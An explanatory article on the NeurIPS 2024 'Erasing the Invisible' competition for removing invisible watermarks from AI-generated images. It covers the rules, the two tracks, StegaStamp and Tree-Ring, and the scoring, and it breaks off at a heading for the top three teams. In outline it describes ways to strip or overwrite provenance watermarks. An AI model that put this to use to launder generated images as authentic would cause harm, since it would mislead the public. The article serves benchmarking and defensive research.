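# Erasing the Invisible: the NeurIPS 2024 competition on removing image watermarks

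## Who ran the competition, why, and under what rules

Erasing the Invisible was a 2024 competition in which teams tried to remove invisible watermarks from images without degrading the images. A team led by University of Maryland researchers organized it for NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the largest academic meetings on machine learning. Each team downloaded a set of watermarked images, altered them and uploaded the results. The organizers' software then measured how many watermarks it could still detect and how much image quality had dropped. Teams in the black-box track had no information about how the organizers had watermarked the images, while teams in the beige-box track knew the method but not its keys or settings.

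### Invisible watermarks and their detectors

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in an image that people cannot see but a matching detector can find. It usually encodes a message, such as a string of binary digits, that identifies the company or user behind the image. Some methods add the message to a finished image, so they work on any image but can leave faint visible marks. Other methods embed the message while an AI model generates the image, which leaves few or no visible traces.

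The detector is the program that decides whether an image carries a given watermark. An, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *WAVES*, a study by many of the people who later ran the competition, describe how it works. The detector decodes a message m′ from the image, often with some errors. It then compares m′ with the message m that the owner embedded, and computes how often a message picked at random would come closer to m′ than m does:

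p = P[ D(ω, m′) < D(m, m′) ]

Here ω is the random message and D is the distance between two messages, such as the number of digits that differ. If p falls below a threshold (0.001 in WAVES), the match is unlikely to be chance, and the detector reports a watermark.

A random string matches a 100-bit message in about 50 places, and in 66 or more places less than once in a thousand tries. A detector can therefore still recognise an image after an attacker has flipped a third of the message, which gives the defender an advantage.

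Detectors also wrongly flag some unwatermarked images. The researchers fixed the share of unwatermarked images flagged, called the false positive rate (FPR), at 0.1% in both WAVES and the competition. An and colleagues wanted a strict limit because a false positive can label a genuine picture as machine-made. Even at 0.1%, a service that checked a million unwatermarked images would wrongly flag about a thousand.

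Watermarks originally protected creators' intellectual property. AI image generators have given them two more uses: telling generated pictures from others, and tracing a picture to the user who made it. The worry behind this, as TRAILS, in *UMD Researchers Organize NeurIPS Competition to Improve AI Watermarks* (2025), described it, is that realistic AI images can spread disinformation and can also cast doubt on authentic photographs. (TRAILS is an institute for trustworthy AI with its base at Maryland.)

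Anyone who wants to pass off a generated picture as real has a reason to remove its watermark. Designers usually test whether a watermark survives the compression and cropping that websites apply to pictures, but one that does may still fail against a person who sets out to destroy it. An and colleagues noted that the commercial version of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, used a watermark that many studies had found vulnerable even to common image manipulations.

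### From WAVES to an open contest

Before 2024, watermark designers each tested their own work differently, so nobody could tell from their results which watermark was the toughest. StegaStamp, whose watermark is meant to survive being photographed on a screen, tested five attacks on 1,000 images. Stable Signature, which builds the mark into part of the image generator, tested twelve attacks on 5,000 images. Both reported the share of message digits that the detector recovered. Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the random noise a generator starts from, tested six attacks and instead reported detection at a false positive rate of 1%.

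An and colleagues tested all three against the same 26 attacks, using images from three collections and a detection false positive rate of 0.1%. The attacks included distortions, such as blurring and cropping; regeneration attacks, in which an AI model redraws the image; and adversarial attacks, which make small calculated changes meant to cause detection errors. For each attack, they recorded how many watermarks the detector still found and how much image quality fell, combining eight quality measures into one.

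StegaStamp was the most robust overall, followed by Tree-Ring and then Stable Signature. The differences between attacks mattered more than this order, and no single attack worked best on every watermark. Under one regeneration attack, averaged over several strengths, the detectors still found 94% of the StegaStamp marks, 61% of the Tree-Ring marks and 0.1% of the Stable Signature marks. One of the adversarial attacks cut detection of Tree-Ring to about half but barely affected the other two.

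The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes WAVES as the first comprehensive benchmark of image watermark robustness. That is fair for AI-generated images, but benchmarks for watermarks in general existed as early as 1999, and An and colleagues cite them.

A weakness of WAVES, and of any benchmark of its kind, is that the people who grade the watermarks also choose the attacks. A watermark that survives the 26 attacks in WAVES may still fail against another one. An and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some attacks and watermarks, and that their ranking of attacks depended on the thresholds and quality measures they chose. They also focused on attackers with very limited knowledge, and expected that an attacker who knew the watermarking algorithm could do better.

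An open contest deals with much of this. Outsiders bring methods that the organizers did not think of, and keep adjusting them as long as the score improves. A beige-box track also lets some of them work with knowledge of the algorithm. In *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding, An and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), the organizers explained more briefly that the field lacked standardized evaluation protocols and large-scale stress tests. WAVES had already supplied a protocol, but large-scale testing was harder for its eleven authors to do by themselves.

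### The organizers and their backers

The idea for the competition came out of a casual chat among academics, Furong Huang told TRAILS. Huang, an associate professor of computer science at Maryland, was a lead organizer. Tom Goldstein, a professor in the same department, took part in the chat, as did researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Google DeepMind. Four Maryland doctoral students led the day-to-day work: Mucong Ding, Tahseen Rabbani, Bang An and Chenghao Deng. All six Maryland researchers had written WAVES with five other people.

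The Erasing the Invisible website (2024) lists 19 affiliations for the organizers: 12 at Maryland, two each at Yale and Johns Hopkins, and one each at Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley and UC San Diego. The number of organizers varies by source. The contest's page on the NeurIPS site, *Erasing the Invisible* (Ding, Rabbani and colleagues), lists 17 people. The technical report has 19 authors, the same 17 plus Kyle Sang and Aakriti Agrawal.

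Several of these people had already worked on watermarking or on attacks against it. Goldstein and Yuxin Wen helped design the Tree-Ring watermark. Xuandong Zhao, Yu-Xiang Wang and Lei Li had co-written a 2023 paper arguing that generative AI can provably remove invisible watermarks, and Mehrdad Saberi and Soheil Feizi had published attacks on detectors of AI images the same year. Including people with both kinds of experience makes a contest less likely to be biased towards either result, but doesn't guarantee that it won't be.

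The University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS), where Huang and Goldstein both hold appointments, gave technical support and helped manage the large amount of data. It also partnered with a startup, Trufo, to offer the prize money. *Welcoming Trufo* (2025), a notice from CEPIC, a picture-industry association that Trufo had just joined, describes the company's business as cryptographic watermarking, which attaches provenance and copyright information to digital files. The sponsor therefore had a commercial interest in which kinds of watermark resist removal. Public money also supported the research. The National Science Foundation's record of the technical report links it to the grant that funds TRAILS.

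NeurIPS selected the competitions from proposals due on 27 March 2024. Its *Call for Competitions* (NeurIPS, 2024) said that reviewers would consider the scientific question, the soundness and fairness of the evaluation, and the logistics. NeurIPS accepted 16 competitions, according to its announcement of the 2024 competitions. Organizers of accepted competitions had to submit an analysis of their contest to the next year's Datasets and Benchmarks track, where reviewers would have the original proposal and organizers would have to justify any departure from it.

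### The plan and the calendar

The competition started later and was much smaller than Ding and colleagues had announced. They had scheduled it for 18 July to 31 October 2024. Teams were to work on 10,000 images, with scores updated as they went along, and then submit their refined methods for a final test on 50,000.

| | Announced | As run |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 18 July | 31 July, for registration and warm-up |
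| Start of scored submissions | No separate date | 16 September |
| Close | 31 October | 7 November |
| Images | 10,000, then 50,000 for the final test | 300 in each track |

The figure of 300 comes from the winning team's paper, *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025).

The organizers delayed the start of submissions twice and extended the deadline once, according to dated notices on the Erasing the Invisible website. On 27 August they moved the start to 9 September, and on 8 September they moved it to 16 September and set the deadline at 5 November. On 5 November they extended the deadline by two days because of a fault on Codabench, the online platform that hosted both tracks. NeurIPS had advised that competitions finish by the end of October "at the absolute latest", and this one finished a week after that.

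The competition lasted about 14 weeks, one fewer than planned, but teams could submit scored entries for only a little over seven. The rest was a warm-up period, for which the organizers released a practice kit. According to the *Getting Started* page of Erasing the Invisible, the scored phase would use different models, watermarks and images from those in the kit. The scoring would build on the kit's measures, so teams could spend August learning how the organizers would judge image damage. On 24 September, a week into the scored phase, the organizers added an interactive demo, a miniature version of the contest.

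They announced the winners on Sunday 15 December at a three-hour workshop at NeurIPS. Rabbani summarized the competition, the winning teams gave short talks, and the afternoon ended with a panel that included Huang and Goldstein.

### The rules

Anyone with a valid email address could register. Each person was limited to one account and one team, but teams could be any size and enter both tracks. The account limit mattered more than in many competitions because every scored upload gave a team some information about detectors it could not inspect, and a person with several accounts could have collected more of it than their rivals.

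Teams could discuss the contest in general terms, and the organizers set up a Slack channel for this, but teams could not share code or submissions with each other. This rule kept the entries separate enough for a meaningful ranking. It also slowed the spread of good ideas during the contest, whereas attackers outside a competition have no reason to follow such a rule.

The organizers also prohibited participants from exploiting loopholes, such as a leaked underlying model, and encouraged them to report any they found. A real attacker would use a leaked model, but because the rules banned this, the contest tested the watermarks themselves. Its scores don't measure how well a company can keep its models and keys secret.

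To be eligible for a prize, a leading team had to share its method and code with the organizers, who checked that the entry was legitimate. Human judges then chose the winners, to guard against images that scored well on the quality measures without looking good. Employees of the University System of Maryland, which includes the organizers' own campus, could not win prizes. By registering, participants accepted that the organizers might adjust the rules if something unexpected happened.

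### The prizes

During the contest, the organizers doubled the prize pool to $6,000 on 8 September, the day they announced the second postponement, and raised it to $7,000 on 22 October, two weeks before what was then the deadline. They divided it as follows, according to Erasing the Invisible's track descriptions.

| | Black-box track | Beige-box track |
|---|---|---|
| First place | $3,200 | $1,200 |
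| Second place | $1,200 | $700 |
| Third place | $700 | None listed |
| Total | $5,100 | $1,900 |

Nearly three quarters of the prize money went to the black-box track, where second prize was as large as first prize in the beige-box track. A team that won both tracks would receive $4,400. The organizers described the black-box track as more realistic because companies commonly keep their watermarking methods confidential. It was also harder, since teams did not know which kind of watermark they faced.

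## The two tracks and the watermarked images

An attacker who knows how a watermark works has a better chance of removing it, so the organizers had to decide how much to tell the teams. Each track had its own images and its own threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do.

### What the teams knew

Erasing the Invisible reports that the beige-box images came with labels naming the watermarking method, while black-box teams received only the images.

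The labels helped teams a good deal because the beige-box track used only two methods, StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, and both had published papers and code. A team could study the code for either method and look up in WAVES how well 26 attacks had worked against it. Shamshad and colleagues, who won both tracks, still did not know which AI model had generated the images.

| Did teams have this? | Black-box track | Beige-box track |
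|---|---|---|
| Name of the watermarking method | No | Yes |
| Keys, hidden messages and settings | No | No |
| Identity of the model that generated the images | No | No |
| A copy of the detector | No | No |
| Scores from the leaderboard | Up to five a day | Up to five a day |

The black-box track represents a situation where a company keeps its watermarking method secret. The beige-box track represents any situation where outsiders know part of the secret, for example because the company published its method or a former employee described it.

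Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, the beige-box track is the better test of a watermark's design, and the black-box track should show how much protection secrecy adds.

The scores can't show this because the two tracks used different images and a different mix of watermarks. The winners' total score was slightly better in the black-box track, where they knew less. That could mean secrecy gives little protection, or that some of the black-box watermarks were weaker. Using the same images in both tracks would have separated the two effects, but teams could enter both tracks, so they could then have used the beige-box labels to identify the black-box watermarks.

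Neither track covered an insider or a thief who has the key or a copy of the detector. Such a person could test any number of changes in private and check whether the watermark was gone before publishing the image. Teams in the competition could only find out by uploading their images to the organizers.

### Feedback from the leaderboard

Teams could submit up to five entries a day in each track and see their scores on the leaderboard. The submission phase lasted 53 days, so a team could receive up to 265 scores per track.

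The black-box track is less strict than it sounds, because teams did not know the watermarking method but could find out whether an attack on it had worked. They could try several attacks, keep the best and adjust it the next day, while an attacker without feedback has to choose just one. Shamshad and colleagues used their leaderboard results to compare AI models for altering the images, and found that one consistently did better than the others.

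Each score covered all 300 images in the track, so a team learned how many watermarks the detector still found but not which ones. A team could narrow this down by changing only one group of images between two uploads, since any change in the score then had to come from that group.

Attackers outside a competition can often get feedback too. *My submission to the ETI Challenge*, a blog post by Suri, a participant, points out that someone who wants to get an image past an online platform's filter can try again if it fails. The platform's response would be about a single image, so it would be more informative than an average over 300. But a platform can block an account after a few failures. If a company offers a public detector for checking where images came from, attackers can query it far more often than five times a day.

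Another drawback of the leaderboard was that teams could tune their attacks on the same images that would decide the ranking. The organizers had planned a separate, larger final test, but the competition ran with a single submission phase. An attack tuned to 300 images over seven weeks may do worse on new ones.

There were also few enough images for teams to inspect each one by eye, as the winners did in the black-box track. This is realistic for someone who can spend a whole day on a single forged photograph, but less so for someone who wants to post thousands of generated pictures to a website.

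A set of 300 also limits the precision of the scores. If an attack leaves 5% of watermarks detectable on average, its result on 300 images could range from about 2.5% to 7.5% by chance. Comparisons between teams are somewhat more reliable than this range suggests, because all the teams in a track worked on the same images.

### StegaStamp and Tree-Ring

The beige-box set contained 150 images with a modified StegaStamp watermark and 150 with a variant of Tree-Ring, according to Shamshad and colleagues. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues, 2025), by another team of participants, gives the same figure for the StegaStamp images. Because of the equal split, a team could not do well by removing only one type of watermark, since the detector would still have found the other type in about half the images.

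StegaStamp adds its message to a finished image. Its designers wanted to hide web links in printed photographs, so that a person could photograph the print and open the link. Serzhenko and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Software converts the link into a string of bits.
2. A neural network called the encoder takes the image and the string, and produces an almost identical image that contains the string.
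3. Someone prints the image and then photographs or scans the print.
4. A second network cleans up the photograph, and a decoder reads the string from it.

A watermark for digital images needs only the encoder and the decoder, which engineers train together. In each round, the encoder marks an image, a program distorts the result in ways that imitate printing, photography and compression, and the decoder tries to read the message. Training then adjusts both networks to reduce reading errors and visible changes. The networks learn to write bits in a way that survives the distortions, without anyone specifying where in the picture each bit should go. In WAVES, An and colleagues tested a version with a 100-bit message.

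Tree-Ring embeds its watermark while a diffusion model generates the image. A diffusion model starts from a grid of random numbers, called noise, and removes the noise in many small steps until a picture remains. The picture depends on the starting noise, and Tree-Ring uses this to carry its watermark.

It places the signal in the noise's Fourier transform, which describes the grid as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. Tree-Ring replaces the values for some of the broadest waves with a fixed key and leaves the rest random:

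F(x)ᵢ = kᵢ for every position i in M

Here x is the starting noise, F(x) is its Fourier transform, k is the key and M is the disc of positions that carry the key. The key has the same value around each ring of the disc, which gives the method its name. Rotating the picture turns each ring onto itself, so the pattern survives. This structure is also meant to let the key withstand cropping, resizing, flipping and blurring.

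To find the watermark, the detector runs the generation process backwards. From the finished picture it estimates the noise x′ that the model started with, and then calculates the average difference between the key and the estimate:

d = (1/|M|) · Σ |kᵢ − F(x′)ᵢ|, summed over every position i in M

where |M| is the number of positions. A small d means that the image probably carries the watermark. The estimate is never exact, partly because the detector does not know what prompt the user typed, but for an unaltered image it is usually close enough. Running the process backwards requires the diffusion model that made the image, or a similar one. By not naming the model, the organizers therefore also withheld part of the Tree-Ring detector.

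StegaStamp and Tree-Ring suit different users. *Where is the Watermark* (2026), a paper on watermark detection, notes that methods like Tree-Ring can embed a signal deep in what an image depicts, but that each depends on a particular model. A news agency could add a StegaStamp watermark to a photograph, but Tree-Ring works only on images that a diffusion model generates. A company that runs such a model could use either method.

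StegaStamp makes small changes to the pixels of an existing picture, while Tree-Ring affects which picture the model produces, so no unmarked version of the image ever exists. An attack that works on one may therefore fail on the other, as happened in WAVES, and a contest with only one of these methods would have provided little evidence about the other.

Shamshad and colleagues do not explain how the organizers' versions differed from the published ones. Even small differences could affect the test's fairness. If the organizers had used the public StegaStamp unchanged, teams could have used its decoder as a rough detector of their own, and the limit of five uploads a day would have restricted them much less on half the images.

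### The black-box images

The black-box set contained a wider variety of watermarks, including some "complex compositions", according to TRAILS. TRAILS counted eight watermarking pipelines across the whole competition, ranging from older, basic models to the state of the art. A pipeline is the whole process of producing a watermarked image, from the source of the image to the embedded signal, so one watermarking method applied to images from two sources could count as two pipelines.

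The competition's website, the TRAILS article and the abstract of the technical report do not identify the black-box watermarks, which ones the organizers combined, the models that generated the images, or the prompts. TRAILS describes the images only as AI-generated. Ding and colleagues released the dataset and evaluation toolkit along with their technical report, and an official list is most likely there. The National Science Foundation's public repository will keep its copy of the report closed until 9 June 2027.

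"Complex compositions" probably refers to images with more than one watermark, which may well become common. *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks* (2025) gives the example of a picture marked by its author to show its origin, by its distributor to track copyright, and by the AI developer to identify the model. The researchers found that such watermarks can coexist with only a small loss in image quality and in how reliably decoders read them. If a detector accepts any one of the marks as proof, an attacker has to remove them all.

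Shamshad and colleagues tried to work out what the organizers had withheld. They examined all 300 black-box images by eye, along with each image's Fourier spectrum, which shows how strongly waves of each width and direction appear in the image. They then sorted the images into four groups.

| Trace that the team saw | Number of images |
|---|---|
| None | 102 |
| Marks near the border of the picture | 49 |
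| Circular pattern in the spectrum | 49 |
| Square pattern in the spectrum | 100 |

The team inferred these groups, so they may not match the organizers' answer key. Images without a visible trace could carry several different watermarks, and two watermarks could leave similar patterns.

If two of the eight pipelines supplied the beige-box set and the other six supplied 50 black-box images each, the sizes of the team's groups would almost exactly match the output of one, one, two and two pipelines. This split is only a guess based on the group sizes, and the organizers' website does not confirm it.

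A second reason the black-box track was less strict than it sounds is that about two thirds of the images had traces regular enough for people to sort them into groups without knowing the method. A company that keeps its watermark secret may therefore still reveal something about it with every image it releases. An attacker with more images can learn more, since a faint pattern that recurs in 49 pictures may be impossible to recognise in one.

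### The warm-up kit

The organizers gave teams a practice kit whose watermarks differed from those in the contest. If the kit had contained the real ones, teams could have studied them for weeks before the daily limit on uploads applied. Erasing the Invisible warned that the kit's watermarks were for practice only.

The quality measures did carry over to the contest, so teams could get their software working and estimate image damage on their own computers. Suri, for example, wrote five of the eight quality measures into the program that altered the images. Teams could then save their five daily uploads for testing whether the organizers' detectors still found the watermarks, which they could not check themselves.

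## How a submission was scored

For each upload, the organizers' software calculated a detection score A, a quality score Q and a total that combined them. Lower was better for all three, and the leaderboard ranked teams by the total.

### Detection

The organizers had to decide how closely a decoded message must match the embedded one to count as a watermark, and Shamshad and colleagues describe how they did it for each watermarking method. They ran the method's detector on 10,000 images without a watermark and measured the distance D between the known message m and each decoded message m′. They then set a threshold τ so that 0.1% of the distances, about ten, fell below it. The same threshold applied to the images that a team uploaded:

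A = (number of uploaded images with D(m, m′) < τ) / 300

One image changes A by 0.0033. The winning black-box entry had an A of 0.043, so the detectors still found 13 of its 300 watermarks.

Shamshad and colleagues call the threshold the "0.001st percentile" of the distances, but they probably meant the 0.001 quantile, which corresponds to a false positive rate of 0.1%. They state that rate in the same passage, and Serzhenko and colleagues also give it. A literal 0.001st percentile would allow only one false alarm in 100,000 images. A detector that strict would miss more watermarks, which would make every team's removal look more successful.

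The threshold is based on only ten false alarms, so the detector's actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. This uncertainty hardly affects the ranking, because every team in a track faced the same thresholds. It would matter more to a company that used the threshold on a million ordinary photographs, where the number of false alarms could range from about 500 to 1,800.

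The organizers took this way of measuring detection from *WAVES*, which explains why it was preferred to the alternatives. The share of message digits that a decoder recovers doesn't show whether the detector would report a watermark. Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve, summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, so a detector can do well on it and still miss many watermarks at the strict thresholds a company would need. A theoretical threshold, based on how often random messages would match, is hard to apply evenly to methods that use different kinds of message.

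A measures only whether the detector finds the expected message. Serzhenko and colleagues replaced the messages in the StegaStamp images with different ones and reported an A of zero, although their images still carried StegaStamp watermarks. This attack fully succeeds against a company that looks for its own message, but it may not succeed against an investigator who only wants to know whether a picture has ever had a watermark of this type, or whether someone has tampered with it.

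### Eight measures of image damage

Q combines the eight quality measures from WAVES. Serzhenko and colleagues give the formula:

Q = 0.00153 FID + 0.00507 CLIP-FID − 0.00222 PSNR − 0.113 SSIM − 0.0988 NMI + 0.341 LPIPS + 0.045 ΔAesthetics − 0.144 ΔArtifacts

| Measure | What it describes | Less damage means |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Average difference between matching pixels, in decibels | Higher |
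| SSIM (structural similarity) | Match in brightness, contrast and pattern, one small area at a time | Higher, up to 1 |
| NMI (normalized mutual information) | How well the pixel values of one image predict those of the other | Higher |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual similarity) | Difference between two images inside a neural network, designed to agree with human judgement | Lower |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Difference between two whole sets of images, based on features that a neural network extracts | Lower |
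| CLIP-FID | The same, with features from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions | Lower |
| ΔAesthetics | Change in a model's rating of how attractive the image is | No loss of appeal |
| ΔArtifacts | Change in a model's rating of visible flaws | No new flaws |

The sizes of the weights say little about importance, because the measures use different scales. FID can reach 85 on a damaged set of images, while SSIM never exceeds 1. PSNR is logarithmic:

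PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here MSE is the average squared difference between matching pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. An increase from 22 to 28 decibels means the typical error has halved, from about 20 brightness levels to 10, but it changes Q by only 0.013.

To put such different quantities on one scale, An and colleagues looked at how each measure varied over all the attacked images in WAVES. They gave the value at the 10% point of this distribution, where damage was slight, a score of 0.1, and the value at the 90% point a score of 0.9. For a measure x, a straight line through those two points gives:

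n(x) = 0.1 + 0.8 · (x − x₁₀) / (x₉₀ − x₁₀)

The organizers then averaged the scores within four categories: pixel comparisons (PSNR, SSIM and NMI), comparisons of whole image sets (FID and CLIP-FID), perception (LPIPS) and ratings (aesthetics and artifacts). They averaged the four category scores to get the final score, so LPIPS counted for a quarter of the result and PSNR for a twelfth.

The competition's weights fit this scheme. If FID counts for an eighth, its weight of 0.00153 implies that the middle 80% of attacked images spanned about 65 FID points. The same calculation gives 30 decibels for PSNR and 0.59 for both SSIM and LPIPS, which are all plausible. If all eight measures had counted equally, NMI would have had a range of 1.01, wider than its entire scale.

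### A missing piece in the formula

The published formula can't be the whole calculation, because it gives negative values for good entries. Shamshad and colleagues report six of the eight measures for their StegaStamp images, before and after they restored the images' quality. The table shows each figure multiplied by its weight.

| Measure | Before restoration | Contribution to Q | After restoration | Contribution to Q |
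|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 85.4 | +0.131 | 30.8 | +0.047 |
| CLIP-FID | 11.8 | +0.060 | 2.8 | +0.014 |
| PSNR | 21.9 | −0.049 | 28.1 | −0.062 |
| SSIM | 0.647 | −0.073 | 0.823 | −0.093 |
| NMI | 0.231 | −0.023 | 0.326 | −0.032 |
| LPIPS | 0.264 | +0.090 | 0.078 | +0.027 |
| Sum | | +0.136 | | −0.099 |

The team's final Q for the whole beige-box track was +0.153. The two missing terms are unlikely to make up a difference of 0.25, because that would take a rise of 1.7 in the artifacts rating, about two and a half times the range that the weights imply for the middle 80% of attacked images in WAVES.

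The most likely explanation is a missing constant. Multiplying out the formula for n(x) gives a weight times x plus a fixed number. The fixed numbers for the eight measures add up to one constant, which Serzhenko and colleagues leave out when they list the weights. The software must have contained a constant or something similar, because the total score squares Q, and if Q were negative, squaring would make a better image score worse.

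Suri dealt with the problem by taking the absolute value of the sum, which has the same flaw. An almost perfect copy would score about 0.3, worse than the winners' visibly altered images at 0.1. The software also needed an upper limit on PSNR, which is infinite for an unchanged image.

However, a constant doesn't explain everything. Restoration improved the four measures that compare images one by one (PSNR, SSIM, NMI and LPIPS) by a combined 0.106. StegaStamp images made up half the track, so if the team left its Tree-Ring images unchanged, these four measures alone should have lowered Q by about 0.053, but Q fell by only 0.039. The ratings may have worsened, or the organizers may have scaled the measures in some further way.

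The signs of the two rating terms make sense if Δ means the value before the attack minus the value after. If the subtraction is reversed, the formula rewards a team for making pictures uglier and adding flaws. Suri's program contains both conventions in different places, so even a careful participant could find this confusing.

It is also unclear which image the software compared each submission with. The watermarked image is the natural choice, because a Tree-Ring picture has no unmarked original. StegaStamp pictures do have one, and if the organizers used it, a team could have improved its Q by cleaning up faint marks the watermark had left.

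The code for the organizers' public demo, furonghuang-lab's *Erasing-Invisible-Demo*, has separate files for image, distribution, perceptual and aesthetic measures, much like the categories in WAVES. This supports the link to the WAVES scheme but doesn't show which constant, signs or reference image the scoring used. The evaluation toolkit that Ding and colleagues released should show this. Until someone checks it, the published weights are best treated as a guide to what improved Q, not as a way to recalculate a team's score.

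### The total score

The total is the straight-line distance from a perfect result, in which the detectors find no watermarks and the images show no damage:

Total = √(A² + Q²)

The winning black-box entry scored √(0.043² + 0.136²) = 0.143. A team that uploaded its images unchanged would have had an A near 1, and so a total of about 1, however good the images looked.

Because the two parts are squared, the larger one dominates the score. In the black-box winner's score, quality accounts for 91% of the sum under the square root. Three successive versions of the same team's beige-box entry show how this affected the team's decisions.

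| Version | Watermarks still found | A | Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark removal only | 7 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.193 |
| With a first round of restoration | 10 | 0.033 | 0.161 | 0.165 |
| With colour and contrast correction | 11 | 0.037 | 0.153 | 0.157 |

Each round of restoration let the detectors find a few more watermarks but still improved the total, because the total was more sensitive to quality than to detection. A small increase in A raises the total by A/Total times that increase, and a small increase in Q raises it by Q/Total times that increase. For the first version, A/Total was 0.12 and Q/Total was 0.99, so a small reduction in Q lowered the total about eight times as much as an equal reduction in A.

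Removing the last seven watermarks from that version without further damaging the images would have improved its total by only 0.001, while restoring the images improved it by 0.036. If the detectors had found 35 watermarks in the restored images, five times as many as at first, the team would still have matched its original total.

Because the slope is zero at A = 0, leaving a few watermarks in place scored slightly better than removing them all. Suppose a team has removed every watermark and has a Q of 0.153. If it swaps seven of its images for the untouched watermarked versions, which the software counts as undamaged, A rises to 0.023, Q falls to about 0.149, and the total improves from 0.153 to 0.151.

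### Objections to the formula

Suri argues that a practical attacker, who can try again after a failure, would care far more about image quality than about detection. An attack that fails half the time but barely damages the image could suit this attacker well. If the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. The formula scores this attack at about 0.5, more than three times worse than the winners' scores.

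Repeated attempts on one picture are rarely independent, though, so the real success rate would be lower. The formula also already came close to Suri's priorities for the winning entries, where a small change in Q affected the score three to four times as much as an equal change in A. An attacker with many pictures to post might instead want A to count more than Q. With an A of 0.04, a detector would still flag 40 out of every 1,000 pictures, which could be enough to expose the account that posted them.

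Because the measures were published, teams could optimize them directly, which can improve the measures without making the pictures look any better. Suri's program used both the measures and their published weights. The winners' restoration step reduced pixel error, which determines PSNR, and also targeted SSIM and LPIPS.

The winners' figures suggest that their gains did not come mainly from fooling the measures their restoration step targeted. FID fell by almost two thirds and CLIP-FID by three quarters, although the step targeted neither. A trick that fooled only the targeted measures would not have lowered these two, but the eight measures overlap, so this is not proof. The human judges were a further safeguard against such tricks.

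The measures can also be too harsh. PSNR and SSIM compare pixels at the same position, so they penalize a picture whose contents have shifted slightly, even if a viewer would not notice. For this reason, Shamshad and colleagues' Tree-Ring images had markedly lower PSNR and SSIM than their StegaStamp images. The Tree-Ring images' CLIP-FID stayed below 5, which suggests their contents had hardly changed.

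FID has a problem with small samples. It treats the features of each set of images as a cloud of points and compares the clouds' centres and shapes:

FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ is the average of the features and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary together. The standard version uses 2,048 features, so Σ contains about two million distinct numbers, but a track had only 300 images to estimate them from. In WAVES, An and colleagues used 5,000 images from each collection.

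Small errors in FID could matter. A 10-point change in FID changes Q by 0.015, which for the winning beige-box entry had the same effect on the score as a dozen detected watermarks. If the software compared the attacked images with the same 300 images before the attack, much of the sampling error would cancel out, because both sets would show the same scenes. FID would then allow fair comparisons between teams within a track, but its values would not be comparable with those from larger studies.

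Averages also hide bad individual results. A set with ten ruined pictures and 290 excellent ones can have the same Q as a set with slight damage throughout, but the difference matters to someone who needs to pass off one particular photograph.

### The case for one number

A leaderboard has to rank teams, but when one team removes more watermarks and another does less damage to the images, their order depends on how the two scores are weighted. In WAVES, An and colleagues avoided this problem by running each attack at several strengths and comparing the damage at the point where detection fell to 95% or 70%. A competition entry is a single set of images, so it can't be compared this way.

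The distance formula has no cutoff. The organizers could instead have ranked teams on quality alone, provided that A was below a limit such as 5%. That rule would be easier to explain and would set a definite standard for removal, but a team with 14 detected images would qualify and a team with 15 would not, even though chance alone can cause a much larger difference. The distance formula also gives poor scores to teams that neglect either removal or quality, whereas multiplying A by Q would give a perfect score to anyone who removed every watermark by ruining the pictures.

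Objections to the exact choice of quality measures may be overstated. When An and colleagues ranked attacks on Tree-Ring images by each of the eight measures in turn, the order barely changed. That supports combining the measures, at least for telling strong attacks from weak ones. Teams with nearly equal totals could still change places under slightly different weights.

The missing constant can change the ranking. Under the square root, a larger constant makes quality count for more and detection for less, whereas in a simple sum, adding the same amount to every team's Q would leave the order unchanged.

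The leaderboard listed A and Q as well as the total, so readers with other priorities can combine them differently. In a weighted sum, for example, the winners' first beige-box version would beat their last only if detection counted about three times as much as quality.

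## Participation, final ranking and what the results showed

Ding and colleagues report that the competition received 2,722 submissions from 298 teams, and TRAILS wrote that the turnout exceeded Huang's expectations. According to the newsletter of CodaLab, the older platform that Codabench is replacing, Codabench handled 83,000 submissions in 2024, and users created 193 public competitions there that year. This competition, which Codabench hosted, accounted for about 3% of those submissions.

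The average team made only about nine submissions. Each track allowed five a day, so a team could make nine in two days, and a team that used its full allowance in both tracks could have made 530. At most five teams can have come close to that total. Most teams probably tried the task for a few days and stopped.

Serzhenko and colleagues report finishing fifth out of 65, a much lower figure for participation. They probably counted only the beige-box leaderboard, since their attack works on StegaStamp and they describe a test on 150 images, the number of StegaStamp images in that track. If the black-box leaderboard also had 65 teams, the two would contain at most 130 of the 298 teams. Either the black-box track was far larger, or many teams never appeared on a final leaderboard. If only 130 teams made all the submissions, they would have averaged 21 each.

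### From the leaderboard to the final ranking

The leaderboard ranked teams automatically, but the organizers did not treat it as final. They reviewed the leading teams' methods and code, and human judges looked at the images.

A code review can catch cheating that the images don't reveal. A team that had obtained a secret key or another team's files could upload images that looked like an honest entry. With the code, the organizers could rerun the method and check whether it produced the submitted images. Code is less useful for detecting a person with several accounts, because someone who made too many uploads may still have used a legitimate method.

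An image can score well on the quality measures and still have an odd texture, a changed face or garbled lettering that a human judge would notice at once. Judges can also spot a few ruined images that would barely affect an average over 300 images. But judges can't see whether a watermark is gone, so the detection score depended entirely on the software.

The published rules of Erasing the Invisible did not specify how many judges there would be, whether they would know whose images they were viewing, or how far they could move a team up or down in the ranking. This let the organizers deal with tricks they had not foreseen, but it also made the final judging harder for outsiders to check than the formula.

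### The top three in each track

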